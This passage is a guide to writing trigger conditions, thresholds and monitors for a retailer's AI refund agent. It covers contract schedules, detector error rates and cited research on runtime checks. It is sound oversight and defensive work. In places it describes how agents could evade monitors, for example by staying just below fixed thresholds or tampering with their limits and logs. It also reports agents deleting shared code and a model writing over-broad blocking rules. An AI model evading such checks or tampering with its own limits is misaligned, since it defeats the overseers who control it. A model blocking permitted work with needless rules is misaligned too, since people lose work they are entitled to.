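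Purpose is the best test of whether an act is against a business's interests, provided that the stated purpose includes lawful and honest conduct. Authority is worth keeping as a second ground, because an unauthorised act can trip the breaker before the harm occurs. Financial loss and reputational damage then measure how serious an act is. The retailer could add the following definition to its contract, but no one can complete Schedule 1 until "seriously" is defined as something software can measure.

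**Schedule 4: Prejudicial acts**

1. **Purpose.** The Agent's purpose is to pay shoppers the refunds that the law and the Customer's refund policy require, to pay no others, and to order the stock that the Customer needs at a reasonable cost. The Agent must do this lawfully and honestly.
2. **Definition.** An act or omission of the Agent, or a series of them, is prejudicial if it (a) seriously undermines the purpose, or is likely to, compared with competent work by a person; or (b) falls outside the Agent's authority and has more than a trivial effect.
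3. **Intent and instructions.** An act may be prejudicial whatever the Agent's reasons. An employee's instruction does not authorise an unlawful act.
4. **Refusals and reports.** The Agent does not act prejudicially by refusing an unlawful instruction or by reporting suspected wrongdoing to the [chair of the audit committee].

The definition still gives the wrong answer in some cases. Suppose the agent learns on a Sunday that the lamps are catching fire and, without permission, e-mails all 9,000 buyers to tell them to unplug theirs. The message exceeds the agent's authority, so the breaker trips, although the retailer would be grateful for the warning. Agency law sometimes excuses a person who acts without authority in an emergency when the principal is out of reach. Copying that exception would be dangerous here, because an agent that mistook a few complaints for an emergency would also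 act on it. The retailer would do better to accept the false trip and give the agent an emergency telephone number.

A mediocre agent may never undermine its purpose seriously enough to count as acting against a business's interests, even if it regularly pays wholesalers 1 per cent more than a good buyer would. Over several years, a retailer could lose more this way than in a dramatic failure. The retailer's remedy is to find a better agent when the contract ends.

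The definition also fails if the person who receives the agent's reports is involved in the wrongdoing. If an agent reports a fraud to the chair of the audit committee and the chair is part of it, the report will have no effect. If the agent then writes to the police, the breaker will suspend it, which protects the fraud. Naming the company's outside auditor as a second recipient would make this failure less likely.

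## Kinds of trigger condition and how to write them

The contract defines a prejudicial act partly by whether it "seriously undermines" the agent's purpose. Software can't apply that test to a refund, but it can detect that the agent has refunded £15,000 since two o'clock. To complete Schedule 1, the retailer and the supplier have to turn the definition into measurable conditions like this one. For each condition, they must agree what to measure, over what period, who measures it and what happens when the condition is met.

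Businesses should start by writing triggers for the actions that can do the most harm. Bristows points out that a system with permission to read data carries a very different risk from one that can send messages, make transactions or set off other processes, and recommends matching the authorisation for an action to its consequences. Most of the refund agent's 100,000 daily actions are lookups, and only 2,000 are refunds. The retailer can let it look up orders freely, cap the refunds it pays on its own, and have a clerk approve the unusual ones.

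Six kinds of condition are available.

| Kind | Form of words | Data needed | Who measures | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | "The Agent does X", or "does X without Y" | Every action the agent attempts | Software that sees the action first | None, since one act is enough |
| Exceeded limit | "X reaches N within period P" | Amounts, times and recipients | Software between the agent and the payment system | One action, an hour or a day |
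| Measured outcome | "At least N of M results are wrong" | Finished work and the right answers | A person, preferably the customer's | A week, or a fixed number of cases |
| Departure from normal | "X differs from its usual level by N per cent" | Past and present behaviour | Monitoring software, often the supplier's | Long enough to even out busy hours |
| Reasonable belief | "[Named person] reasonably believes that..." | Whatever that person knows | That person | None |
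| Outside event | "[Court or authority] orders..." | The official notice | Whoever receives it | From receipt |

### Forbidden acts

A forbidden act can trip the breaker the first time it happens, without waiting for a pattern. This kind of trigger suits acts that are never right, such as using another person's login.

Other acts are harmful only when something is missing, so the condition has to name the missing thing. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes three gaps that should make an agent pause: it lacks information that the action requires, it can't confirm a fact it relies on, or nobody has approved the action. The refund agent should not pay a refund without an order number, or without knowing whether an earlier attempt went through. For refunds above £100, it also needs a clerk's approval.

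The condition should cover attempted acts as well as completed ones. According to Bristows' *Spotlight on Agentic AI*, incidents where a guardrail stopped an agent just in time give a business some of its best evidence of where the agent's boundary actually is. Even then, a list of forbidden acts misses any act that nobody thought to list, as well as harm done entirely through permitted acts, such as thousands of undeserved £40 refunds.

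### Limits on value, volume and counterparty

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway through which a company's staff use AI models from several vendors. Each spending rule has the form "when a user's spending in a given category crosses a threshold within a given period, take these actions". One example sends a warning e-mail at 90 per cent of a monthly allowance, then blocks further use at 100 per cent. The rules are on by default so that a cap doesn't fail because somebody forgot to switch it on.

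A limit's time period needs careful wording. If the refund agent may pay up to £15,000 "in an hour" and the software resets its count on the hour, a faulty agent can pay £15,000 at 1:59 and another £15,000 at 2:00. Writing "in any period of 60 minutes" prevents this.

A limit on the total also applies in the same way whether 375 refunds of £40 go to 375 shoppers or to one fraudster, so the retailer needs a separate limit for each order or shopper. No upper limit will detect an agent that has started to refuse every refund.

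### Measured outcomes

An error rate comes closest to measuring what the retailer cares about, but someone has to determine which refunds were wrong. Complaints are a poor substitute, because shoppers who receive too much money seldom complain. A clerk could instead check 200 randomly chosen refunds a week, which would take three hours and 20 minutes at a minute each. The clerk should work for the retailer, since the supplier has an interest in finding few mistakes.

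The retailer also needs access to the data. Clifford Chance warns that a customer without explicit rights may not be able to get an agent's logs or any trace of how it reached a decision.

Measuring a rate over a fixed number of cases can work better than measuring it over a fixed time. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) deals with agents that start a task before they know that anyone will need it. If the estimated success rate over 100 trials falls more than 20 per cent below the rate for the previous 500, the software becomes more cautious for an hour. The refund agent pays 100 refunds in about 72 minutes on average but might take all night on a quiet Tuesday, when a rate based on the six refunds since midnight would mean very little.

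Sampling is a poor way to catch rare, expensive mistakes. A clerk who checks 200 of 14,000 weekly refunds has about a 1 in 70 chance of seeing any particular one, so catching a single huge payment requires a limit on refund size.

### Departures from normal behaviour

Software can detect a change in an agent's behaviour even when it can't check whether the agent's decisions are right. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), on AI agents in finance, proposes comparing an agent's decisions with their usual distribution and watching for repeated approaches to a limit before the agent crosses it. If the refund agent suddenly pays dozens of refunds of £99, just under the £100 limit, somebody has probably told shoppers what to ask for.

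Such a condition can detect a trick that nobody foresaw, but not an agent that has been making mistakes since its first day, because those mistakes are part of its normal behaviour.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) tested one version in a simulation, with 100 tasks for each agent. Ten normal agents stayed between 0.6 and 0.9 times the threshold, while seven altered ones reached 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold. The alterations were large, so the test doesn't show that the method would catch a small drift.

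Software has to add up small departures to catch them. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) sets one threshold for bursts and another for an accumulated score that fades with time. At each step, the software multiplies the old score by a number γ below 1 and adds the new departure, *u*. If *u* stays constant, the score approaches *u*/(1 − γ). Suppose the retailer updates the score daily with γ = 0.9 and a threshold of £5,000. An agent that overpays by £600 a day pushes the score towards £6,000 and eventually trips the breaker. An agent that overpays by £300 a day never trips it, because the score levels off at £3,000. γ and the threshold together determine how much steady loss the retailer tolerates.

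Something outside the agent may also cause a departure. *ARC-2*, a proposal for monitoring robots (Eide and Holt, 2026), treats a change in the surroundings separately from a change in the machine. If a warehouse has gradually changed while its robot works as before, the operator should test the robot again under the new conditions or revise its permitted range of use, rather than cut its authority.

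### A person's reasonable belief

The contract needs a condition that lets a person suspend the AI system because of something they hear. For example, a wholesaler may phone to ask why the retailer has ordered 50,000 lamps, and none of the retailer's software monitors phone calls.

The condition should identify the person by role and specify what they must believe, for example that the agent is causing serious harm or is about to. "Suspects" is a lower threshold than "believes" and suits a short suspension for investigation. Bristows advises businesses to decide in advance who may suspend an agent during an incident. Otherwise, the engineer who takes the wholesaler's call may spend an hour looking for someone with the authority to suspend it.

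This condition fails when nobody is on duty, or when the person on duty is afraid of being blamed for a false trip. The retailer can reduce that fear by promising staff that an honest mistake won't count against them. Like OpenAI, it can also set a time limit for explaining an alert.

### Outside events

The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline was unrelated to the behavior of any particular customer's agent, so only a trigger condition about outside events would have covered it.

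The contract should refer to "a court or public authority" rather than name a single regulator. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) reports on a paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four UK regulators. One retail AI assistant could raise concerns for all four, which cover data protection, financial services, online safety, and competition and consumer law. The contract should also use the word "orders", because a few questions from a regulator shouldn't stop the agent.

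Changes by suppliers can also count as outside events. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution* requires every part of the system that uses a model to return to shadow mode for 24 hours when the model is replaced by a new version. The refund agent could keep paying refunds with the old version of the model while the new version only proposed them.

These conditions work only if somebody reads the notice. The contract should give an address for notices and name a deputy to check it during holidays, since an order that arrives on Christmas Eve may otherwise sit unopened until January.

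### From a written condition to a software rule

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) breaks a written requirement into seven parts: who acts, what kind of action it is, what it affects, the circumstances, the decision, the evidence to keep and the person responsible. "Refunds above £100 need approval" leaves out several of these. In the full version of the rule, the refund agent (who) asks to pay a refund (action) through the payment system (what it affects). If the amount exceeds £100 (circumstances), the software holds the payment for a clerk to approve (decision) and records the clerk's name and the time (evidence). The finance manager is responsible for the rule.

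Koch also gives a test for whether software should enforce a requirement while the agent is running. A requirement passes if the software can observe the event before it happens, the rule is precise, the interruption is tolerable, and a later review would be too late. In his example of a purchasing agent, requiring human approval for purchases above €5,000 passes, but requiring the agent to rank suppliers fairly does not, because fairness calls for judgement. In the refund agent's contract, "a reasonable cost" for stock fails for the same reason, so a person should check a sample of orders.

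AgentSpec, a small programming language for such rules, comes from Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*. Each rule names an event, one or more checks and a response. When the event occurs, the software runs the checks, and if they are all true, it carries out the response. It can stop the agent, ask a person, take an action chosen in advance or make the model reconsider. The developers' own example asks the user before sending money to anyone outside the family. A version for the refund agent could look like this:

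```
rule @hold_large_refund
trigger
  Refund
check
  amount_above_100
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

A programmer has to write `amount_above_100` as a short function that returns true or false. An hourly limit needs a function that looks up total refunds to all shoppers for the hour, because the agent's record of one conversation contains only that shopper's refund.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, control a simulated household robot and drive a car. It stopped more than 90 per cent of the unsafe code. The robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks with AgentSpec running, although without it the robot had completed 79 per cent of those likely to break something. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent. The checks took only milliseconds. The developers wrote the rules AgentSpec enforced from descriptions of the dangers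 in the tests, so the results are good evidence that rules can stop known dangers but little evidence that they can stop unknown ones.

They also asked OpenAI's o1 model to write the rules, which caught 87.26 per cent of the risky code. Some rules were too narrow, such as one that protected only the files named in its examples. Others were too rigid. When asked to prevent dangerous pouring, the model banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. A model asked to "prevent suspicious refunds" could similarly write a rule that blocks every refund, so a person at the retailer should read each rule before it goes live.

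Like the breaker itself, these rules are safer outside the model. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian compared outside checks with written instructions in 144 simulated scenarios. With the safety rules in its instructions, GPT-4o completed only 4.2 per cent of the authorised tasks, down from 79.2 per cent without any rules. With checks outside the model, it completed 91.7 per cent and blocked 90 per cent of the hazardous actions. There were only 24 authorised tasks, so 4.2 per cent is a single success, but the difference is still large. Some models performed much better with written instructions, so a business would have to test its own.

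Software also needs a way to combine several checks. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a Runtime Assurance Contract, which is a design for software rules, not a legal agreement. It assigns each proposed action one of three outcomes: "allow", "require review" or "deny". Every mandatory check must pass before the agent acts, and a check that returns no answer counts against the action. If nobody is available to review an action, it waits or stops rather than going ahead by default. An approval also lapses if the details change, so approval for a £120 refund doesn't cover one of £1,200.

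Zabolotnii argues mainly against adding the warning signs into one score. Suppose the retailer gives a weight of 0.45 to an unfamiliar card, 0.30 to a second refund on the same order and 0.25 to an amount above £100, and stops any refund that scores 0.6 or more. A refund to an unfamiliar card then goes through if there are no other warning signs. Zabolotnii proves that, for signs that are either present or absent, a score makes the same decisions as separate checks only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. In this example, the threshold would have to be 0.25 or lower, so that any single sign stops the refund.

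Zabolotnii constructed 174 cases for a coding agent. A score with these weights let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked, while separate checks let through none. On cases written by another company's model, which hadn't been shown the checks, the separate checks let through 35 of 79 harmful actions, and a carefully tuned score let through the same 35. Zabolotnii attributed some of these misses to the test itself, but he counted 16 of 62 as real failures. If none of the retailer's checks covers a particular danger, combining them differently won't help.

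AgentSpec is the better tested of the two, although only in benchmarks and simulations. Zabolotnii calls his contract a "design proposition" and has tried it only on synthetic cases. The retailer can still use the contract's treatment of unanswered checks, since holding a payment for a few hours does little harm.

### Markets with many agents

If the wholesalers also use agents, some faults will appear only in the market as a whole. For example, two agents might trade the same lamps back and forth all night, each within its own limits. The breakers that Tomašev and colleagues propose for such markets would monitor surges in trading, concentrated resources and the rate at which agents create new tools. Proposed responses milder than a full pause include making each transaction more expensive.

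Further proposed triggers respond to sudden gains in ability, such as a jump in success on test tasks or one agent rapidly creating others. The software would isolate the agents concerned and ration their computing power. In an emergency, the overseers could switch off the tools that agents use to modify themselves.

Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents in these markets to learn to stay just below fixed thresholds, for instance by spacing out their transactions, so they suggest keeping the exact triggers secret and changing them. A supplier must see the conditions to agree to them, but the agent doesn't need to, so the retailer should keep Schedule 1 out of the agent's instructions and any files it can search. The parties could also agree a range, say £14,000 to £15,000 an hour, and let the software pick a new limit within it each day.

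### The refund agent's schedule

Eide and Holt recommend pairing weak signals with responses that cause little disruption, because most weak signals are false alarms. The schedule below follows this advice. The "gate" is the small program between the agent and the systems that send its refunds and orders. The numbers in brackets are starting points, and the parties should test them against the retailer's own records.

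**Schedule 1: Conditions and responses**

- **Hold:** the gate keeps an action waiting until a clerk approves or rejects it.
- **Slow:** the gate lets through at most one refund every [ten] seconds.
- **Review:** a clerk decides every action of the affected kind.
- **Suspend:** the breaker trips for the whole Agent or the part stated.

| Kind | Condition | Who measures it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
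| Forbidden act | The Agent uses a login that the Customer did not give it, or tries to change its limits, logs or breaker | Supplier's software, at each attempt | Suspend the Agent |
| Forbidden act | The Agent tries to send a refund to a card that did not pay for the order | Gate, at each attempt | Hold; suspend refunds after [20] attempts in any 60 minutes |
| Limit | A refund exceeds £[100], the order has already had a refund, or the wholesaler is not on the Customer's list | Gate, at each action | Hold |
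| Limit | Refunds in any 60 minutes reach £[7,500] | Gate, continuously | Slow; suspend refunds unless the Customer's duty manager confirms within [15] minutes that they are genuine |
| Limit | Refunds in any 60 minutes reach £[15,000] | Gate, continuously | Suspend refunds |
| Outcome | At least [8] of [200] refunds picked at random are wrong | Customer's clerk, weekly | Check [200] more from the latest day; if at least [8] are wrong again, review refunds of that kind |
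| Departure | The average refund over seven days differs from £[40] by at least [10] per cent | Supplier's software, daily | Clerk checks [200] refunds at once |
| Departure | Over [three] days, the Agent refuses at least twice its usual share of claims | Supplier's software, daily | Clerk checks [200] refusals at once |
| Belief | The Supplier's duty engineer reasonably believes that the Agent is causing or is about to cause serious harm | The engineer | Suspend the affected part |
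| Outside event | A court or public authority orders either party to stop or limit something the Agent does | Whoever receives the order | Suspend that part |
| Outside event | The Supplier wants to use a new version of the AI model | Supplier | Run it in shadow mode for [24] hours first |
| Outside event | The Customer recalls a product | Customer's product-safety manager | Apply the recall limit and hold all orders for that product |

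**Recall limit.** Before announcing a recall, the Customer gives the Supplier a list of the affected orders. The gate allows one refund of the purchase price for each listed order, and these refunds do not count towards any other limit or average.

**Usual levels.** The £[40] average and the usual share of refusals change only if both parties agree in writing.

Paragraph 2 of the clause, as first drafted, makes the breaker trip whenever any condition in Schedule 1 occurs. The parties should replace it with: "The Supplier shall monitor the Agent for the conditions in Schedule 1 that its software or the gate measures, and shall ensure that the stated response follows without waiting for any person, unless the Schedule says otherwise. Each party shall carry out the other responses promptly." Paragraph 4 gives the supplier a right to stop the agent, which the condition about the engineer's belief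 turns into a duty. The retailer needs no matching condition because paragraph 3 lets it trip the breaker for any reason.

### A burst of refunds

Suppose the agent has paid out £3,300 in the past hour when a fault makes it send three undeserved £40 refunds a second, each for a different order. No refund exceeds £100 and each goes to the right card, so the gate doesn't hold any of them.

After 35 seconds, the hour's total reaches £7,500 and the gate slows the agent to one refund every ten seconds. By then, the fault has cost £4,200. If the duty manager doesn't answer the alert, 90 more refunds costing £3,600 go out over the next 15 minutes before the gate suspends refunds, bringing the total loss to £7,800. With only a £15,000 limit and a 35-second stop, the same fault cost about £15,900.

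About 2,600 more refunds are waiting at the gate by this time, so the breaker has to freeze them as well.

The manager might also wrongly assume after five minutes that a sale has caused the rush, and confirm that the refunds are genuine. The gate would then return to full speed, and the faulty refunds would reach the £15,000 limit in about another minute. Her confirmation doesn't lift this higher limit because it exists partly to catch such mistakes.

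### A slow rise in over-generous refunds

The retailer's policy is to refund half the price of goods the shopper has used. Suppose the agent consults its own past decisions, so one generous refund becomes a precedent for the next. It overpays 20 shoppers by £20 each on the first day, 40 shoppers on the second, 60 on the third, and so on.

The hourly limits are never triggered, because even on day 23 the agent pays out only about £3,700 an hour on average, well under the £7,500 at which the gate would slow it.

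The problem first shows up in the clerk's weekly sample. In the first week, an average of 4 per cent of refunds are too generous. If another 1 per cent are wrong for the usual reasons, the clerk should find about ten mistakes among 200 refunds, above the limit of eight. A second sample, taken from day 8, should contain about 18. From day 9, clerks decide every refund for used goods. By then, the agent has overpaid by £14,400. If the first sample happens to contain only seven mistakes, the response comes a week later and the loss is £48,000.

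The average refund rises by 20p a day. The seven-day average reaches £44, which is 10 per cent above normal, on day 23, by which time the retailer has lost £110,400. That is late, but it gives the retailer a backup if the clerk is ill or careless. This trigger works only because the £40 average is fixed. If the software compared each week with the previous four, the baseline would rise along with the refunds, and the difference would never exceed about 8 per cent.

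Suspending all refunds would be the wrong response to this fault, because the agent would overpay by £3,600 on day 9, while a day without it costs the retailer £20,000. Review stops the overpayments and lets the agent handle everything else while the supplier clears the bad precedents from its records.

### A large but legitimate recall

The retailer now learns that its £40 lamps can catch fire and recalls all 9,000. In the first hour, 1,500 buyers ask for refunds, and the agent handles every request correctly.

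If nobody has told the supplier about the recall, £40 refunds reach the gate at about £1,000 a minute. The gate can't distinguish them from the burst, so it slows the agent after about four minutes. A duty manager who has seen the recall notice can confirm the refunds, but they will then reach the £15,000 limit within minutes. If nobody has told her either, the gate suspends refunds about 19 minutes after the announcement, when fewer than 200 buyers have their money. The finance manager can declare a false trip and restart the agent within 30 minutes, but the gate would soon stop it again under the same limits. The limits are wrong for the new circumstances, as in Eide and Holt's example of the changed warehouse, and only the recall limit fixes this.

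Once the gate has the list of orders, it can pay all 9,000 refunds, a total of £360,000, as quickly as the claims arrive. It still applies the ordinary limits to every other refund, so it can catch a fault elsewhere during the recall. Someone who steals an order number gains little, because the gate holds any refund to a card that wasn't used to buy the lamp. Buyers who paid cash in a shop have no card to refund, so clerks will have to handle their claims.

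The agent also orders stock. When staff take the recalled lamps off the shelves, it may detect only that stock has fallen to zero and order several hundred more. The hold on orders for the recalled product prevents this.

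## Setting thresholds: false alarms and missed harm

The bracketed numbers in the refund agent's Schedule 1 are only starting points. A lower threshold causes more false trips, and a higher one lets more harm through. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga compares a kill switch to a brake, which "doesn't tell you when to press it". The retailer can use a few error rates and two sums of money to work out where to set each threshold.

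### How often an alarm is real

Suppose the supplier adds a detector, a program that checks each of the agent's actions and raises an alarm when one looks prejudicial. It raises an alarm for 95 per cent of prejudicial actions (the detection rate) and 0.5 per cent of harmless ones (the false-positive rate). One in 50,000 of all actions is prejudicial (the base rate), which amounts to two a day.

| Actions in a day | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
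|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudicial | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Harmless | 500 | 99,498 | 99,998 |

The detector raises about 502 alarms a day, of which 1.9, or one in 264, are real. The share of alarms that are real is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the base rate, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate.

People who hear "95 per cent" usually expect a much better result, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through the same proportions for a computer network with 100,000 events and two break-ins a day. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. For the refund agent, perfect detection would barely change the 0.4 per cent, while a tenfold cut in false positives would raise it to 3.7 per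 cent.

Test results can hide the problem if harmful cases are more common in the test than in use. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the test cases. If half the cases in a test were harmful, 99.5 per cent of the refund detector's alarms would be real. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues built ranked an attacked session above a normal one 88 per cent of the time, but it would raise about 12 false alarms for every real one if 2 per cent of sessions were attacks. The retailer should ask the supplier for the detection and false-positive rates separately, then use its own base rate to estimate what share of alarms would be real.

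The retailer can also choose the false-positive rate. Most detectors score each action, and somebody sets the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, set their threshold using only successful runs of customer-service agents, so they didn't need a collection of known failures. The retailer could score 10,000 refunds that clerks have confirmed as correct and set the threshold so that the 50 highest scores raise an alarm. That gives a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent, but this rate doesn't measure how much harm the detector misses.

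Checking fewer actions is often the easiest improvement. If both of the day's prejudicial actions are refunds and the detector checks only the 2,000 refunds, it raises about ten false alarms instead of 500, and 16 per cent of its alarms are real. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide to automatic checks on the company's coding agent Codex, similarly recommends changing the boundary that determines which actions are reviewed if too many mundane ones need review. The retailer would still need some control on lookups, since an agent can leak customer data without issuing a refund.

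### When an alarm justifies suspension

Suspending the agent is worthwhile when *pL* > *C*, where *p* is the probability of harm, *L* is the loss that suspension would avoid and *C* is the cost of stopping. The threshold probability is therefore *C*/*L*.

Suppose the detector raises an alarm about a stock order that would commit the retailer to £500,000 of goods it can't return. A day without the agent costs £20,000, so the retailer should suspend the agent if the probability of harm is above 4 per cent. If harm is as rare among large orders as among other actions, the probability after one alarm is 0.38 per cent. Suspension would then cost £20,000 to avoid an expected loss of about £1,900, so it isn't justified.

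Now suppose a second detector, equally accurate and independent of the first, raises an alarm about the same order. An alarm is 190 times as likely for a prejudicial action as for a harmless one (95 per cent divided by 0.5 per cent), so each alarm multiplies the odds of harm by 190. The odds start at 1 to 49,999. One alarm raises them to 190 to 49,999, and two raise them to 36,100 to 49,999, a probability of 42 per cent. The expected loss is now about £210,000, so the retailer should suspend the agent. However, waiting for both alarms means missing almost 10 per cent of prejudicial actions, instead of the 5 per cent that one detector misses.

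The rule also shows when a milder response is better. Pausing the agent for an hour while someone phones the wholesaler costs about £830, so the threshold for that pause is 0.17 per cent, and one alarm is enough to justify it. One undeserved £40 refund can never justify a day's suspension, however certain the retailer is. *L* includes only what the retailer can still save. If it has already lost £300,000 of the £500,000, the threshold for a day's suspension rises to 10 per cent.

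*RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, calculates the highest false-alarm rate at which stopping is still worthwhile. For the large stock orders, that rate is about one in 2,200. The refund detector would have to raise one-eleventh as many false alarms before one alarm could justify a full day's suspension.

Stopping an agent can also fail to prevent the harm, or spoil work that was going well. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) accounts for both with a rule that intervening helps only when the failure rate exceeds *d*/(*r* + *d*), where *r* is the share of failing tasks that an intervention rescues and *d* is now the share of good tasks it ruins. An intervention that rescues half the failures and ruins a tenth of the successes helps only if more than about 17 per cent of tasks would otherwise fail. The paper recommends estimating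 these rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. A pilot of that size works for common failures, but 100 actions would almost certainly include none of the refund agent's prejudicial ones, so the supplier would have to stage some.

The detector should not be given the cost of an outage. *C* and *L* belong in the rule that decides what to do with its estimate. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) gave AI code reviewers the same evidence about the same patches, but told them in one version that accepting a bad patch was ten times as costly as rejecting a good one. Their estimates of the probability of failure changed by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. If the retailer's detector changed its estimates in this way, the software would count the cost twice, once in the estimate and again in the rule.

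### Why alarms are seldom independent

The 42 per cent figure holds only if the two detectors make mistakes independently. They'll probably use the same order history, and may run on the same AI model. If one flags a harmless order that is unusual because the retailer is opening a new shop, the other will probably flag it too.

Suppose the second detector flags half of the harmless orders that the first flagged, instead of 0.5 per cent. Its alarm then only about doubles the odds of harm, and the probability after two alarms is 0.7 per cent. The retailer shouldn't suspend the agent at that probability, though it would have at 42 per cent, and the dashboard looks the same in both cases.

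Repeated alarms from one detector have the same weakness. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) found that a monitor's flags clustered, so 59 per cent of episodes had at least one flag. About 69 per cent would have had one if the flags had been independent. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists merging alerts from the same failure as an open problem in the field.

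The retailer can get more independent evidence from a different source, such as a stock count or a call to the wholesaler, but the loss may grow in the meantime. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats this as a choice of how long to wait, because responding to every signal is expensive and ignoring them makes the detector useless. The retailer can hold the stock order while it checks, though, so it loses little by waiting.

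### An error-rate trigger

An audit avoids some of these problems because a clerk works out which decisions were wrong. Under the schedule, a clerk checks 200 refunds a week. Suppose instead that the supplier promises an error rate of 2 per cent, the clerk checks 200 randomly chosen decisions every day, and the breaker trips if 11 or more of them are wrong.

At the promised rate, the clerk should find an average of four errors a day, but chance will sometimes produce more. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of finding exactly *k* errors is C(200, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(200 − *k*), where C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* decisions from 200. The probability of a trip is the sum of these probabilities for every *k* from 11 to 200. The last column of the table shows a cumulative test, explained below.

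| True error rate | Errors expected in 200 | Chance of a trip each day | Average days until the daily test trips | Average days until the cumulative test trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 0.25% | 395 | 417 |
| 3% | 6 | 4.0% | 25 | 12 |
| 4% | 8 | 18% | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 5% | 10 | 42% | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 8% | 16 | 93% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the agent's error rate is the 2 per cent that the supplier promised, the daily test causes a false trip a little less than once a year. The test nearly always detects an error rate of 8 per cent on the first day. At 5 per cent, it misses the problem on more than half of days but has a 93 per cent chance of tripping the breaker within five days. At 3 per cent, the agent runs for 25 days on average before the breaker trips.

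Lowering the threshold to nine errors would raise the daily chance of a trip at a 5 per cent error rate from 42 to 67 per cent. It would also cause about seven false trips a year, costing the retailer about £147,000 if each suspended the system for a day.

The daily test is slow because it ignores errors the clerk found on earlier days. A week of nine-error days would be strong evidence of a problem, even though one such day could easily be bad luck. A cumulative test, which statisticians call a CUSUM, keeps a running score. Each evening, the software adds the day's errors, subtracts an allowance of six, and resets the score to zero if it is negative. The breaker trips when the score reaches six. The allowance lies between the four errors expected at the promised rate and the eight expected at double that rate.

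Suppose an agent is slowly getting worse, and the clerk finds 5, 7, 8, 8 and 9 errors on successive days. The daily test never trips. The cumulative score goes from 0 to 1, 3, 5 and then 8, so the breaker trips on the fifth day. As the table shows, the cumulative test causes slightly fewer false trips than the daily one and detects a 3 per cent error rate in half the time. Both tests detect a sudden jump to 8 per cent on the first day.

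Real audits will do worse than the table shows. Its figures are based on a constant error rate, but a properly working agent may make more mistakes on busy or unusual days, which would cause extra false trips. The clerk also makes mistakes. If she overlooks one error in five, an agent with a 5 per cent error rate appears to have a rate of 4 per cent, and the chance of a trip on any day falls from 42 to 18 per cent.

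Fresh random samples are also a practical way to get independent alarms. Under the schedule, eight errors in the weekly sample of 200 trigger another 200 checks. If the true error rate is 2 per cent, one sample reaches eight errors about 4.9 per cent of the time, but both do so only 0.24 per cent of the time.

An error rate counts a £4 mistake and a £900 mistake equally, so the retailer still needs its separate limits on large refunds. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) warns that watching averages creates false confidence for similar reasons.

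### Error rates in deployed systems

Few companies publish error rates for the checks on their agents. The best figures come from coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews risky actions by its coding agent, Claude Code, in place of a human approver. Anthropic built it partly because the agent had made mistakes such as deleting shared code branches after misreading an instruction.

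The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, tuned to err towards blocking, wrongly flags 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and misses 6.6 per cent of real harmful ones. A slower stage then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. Together, the two stages wrongly block 0.4 per cent of harmless actions and miss 17 per cent of the harmful ones.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
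|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions refused | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions | 0.9% of actions that needed review |
| Harmful actions missed | 17% of 52 real ones; 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 9.7% of synthetic cases of overreach |
| Refusals that stop the agent | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the Codex error rates, and OpenAI's guide describes the Codex stopping rule. In both cases the company tested its own product.

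With Anthropic's rates, the refund agent's detector would raise 400 false alarms a day and catch an average of 1.7 of the two prejudicial actions. About 0.4 per cent of alarms would be real, the same as before, so the optimistic assumption of a 95 per cent detection rate hardly affects the result. The 17 per cent miss rate is rough because it represents about nine misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The false-positive rate is based on 10,000 actions and is much more reliable, at least for the work Anthropic's own employees do.

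Refusal rates also depend on which actions a company counts. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted area and needed no review. The reviewer refused seven of the other 720, which is about 1 per cent of the reviewed actions but 0.07 per cent of all actions. Some of the seven may have deserved refusal. A retailer comparing suppliers should check that their rates use the same denominator.

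Neither system stops the agent after one refusal. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals and asked the user after the other three. Anthropic points out that a false positive in Claude Code leads to one retry, whereas ending the session each time would be a serious problem in long tasks, even at a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent.

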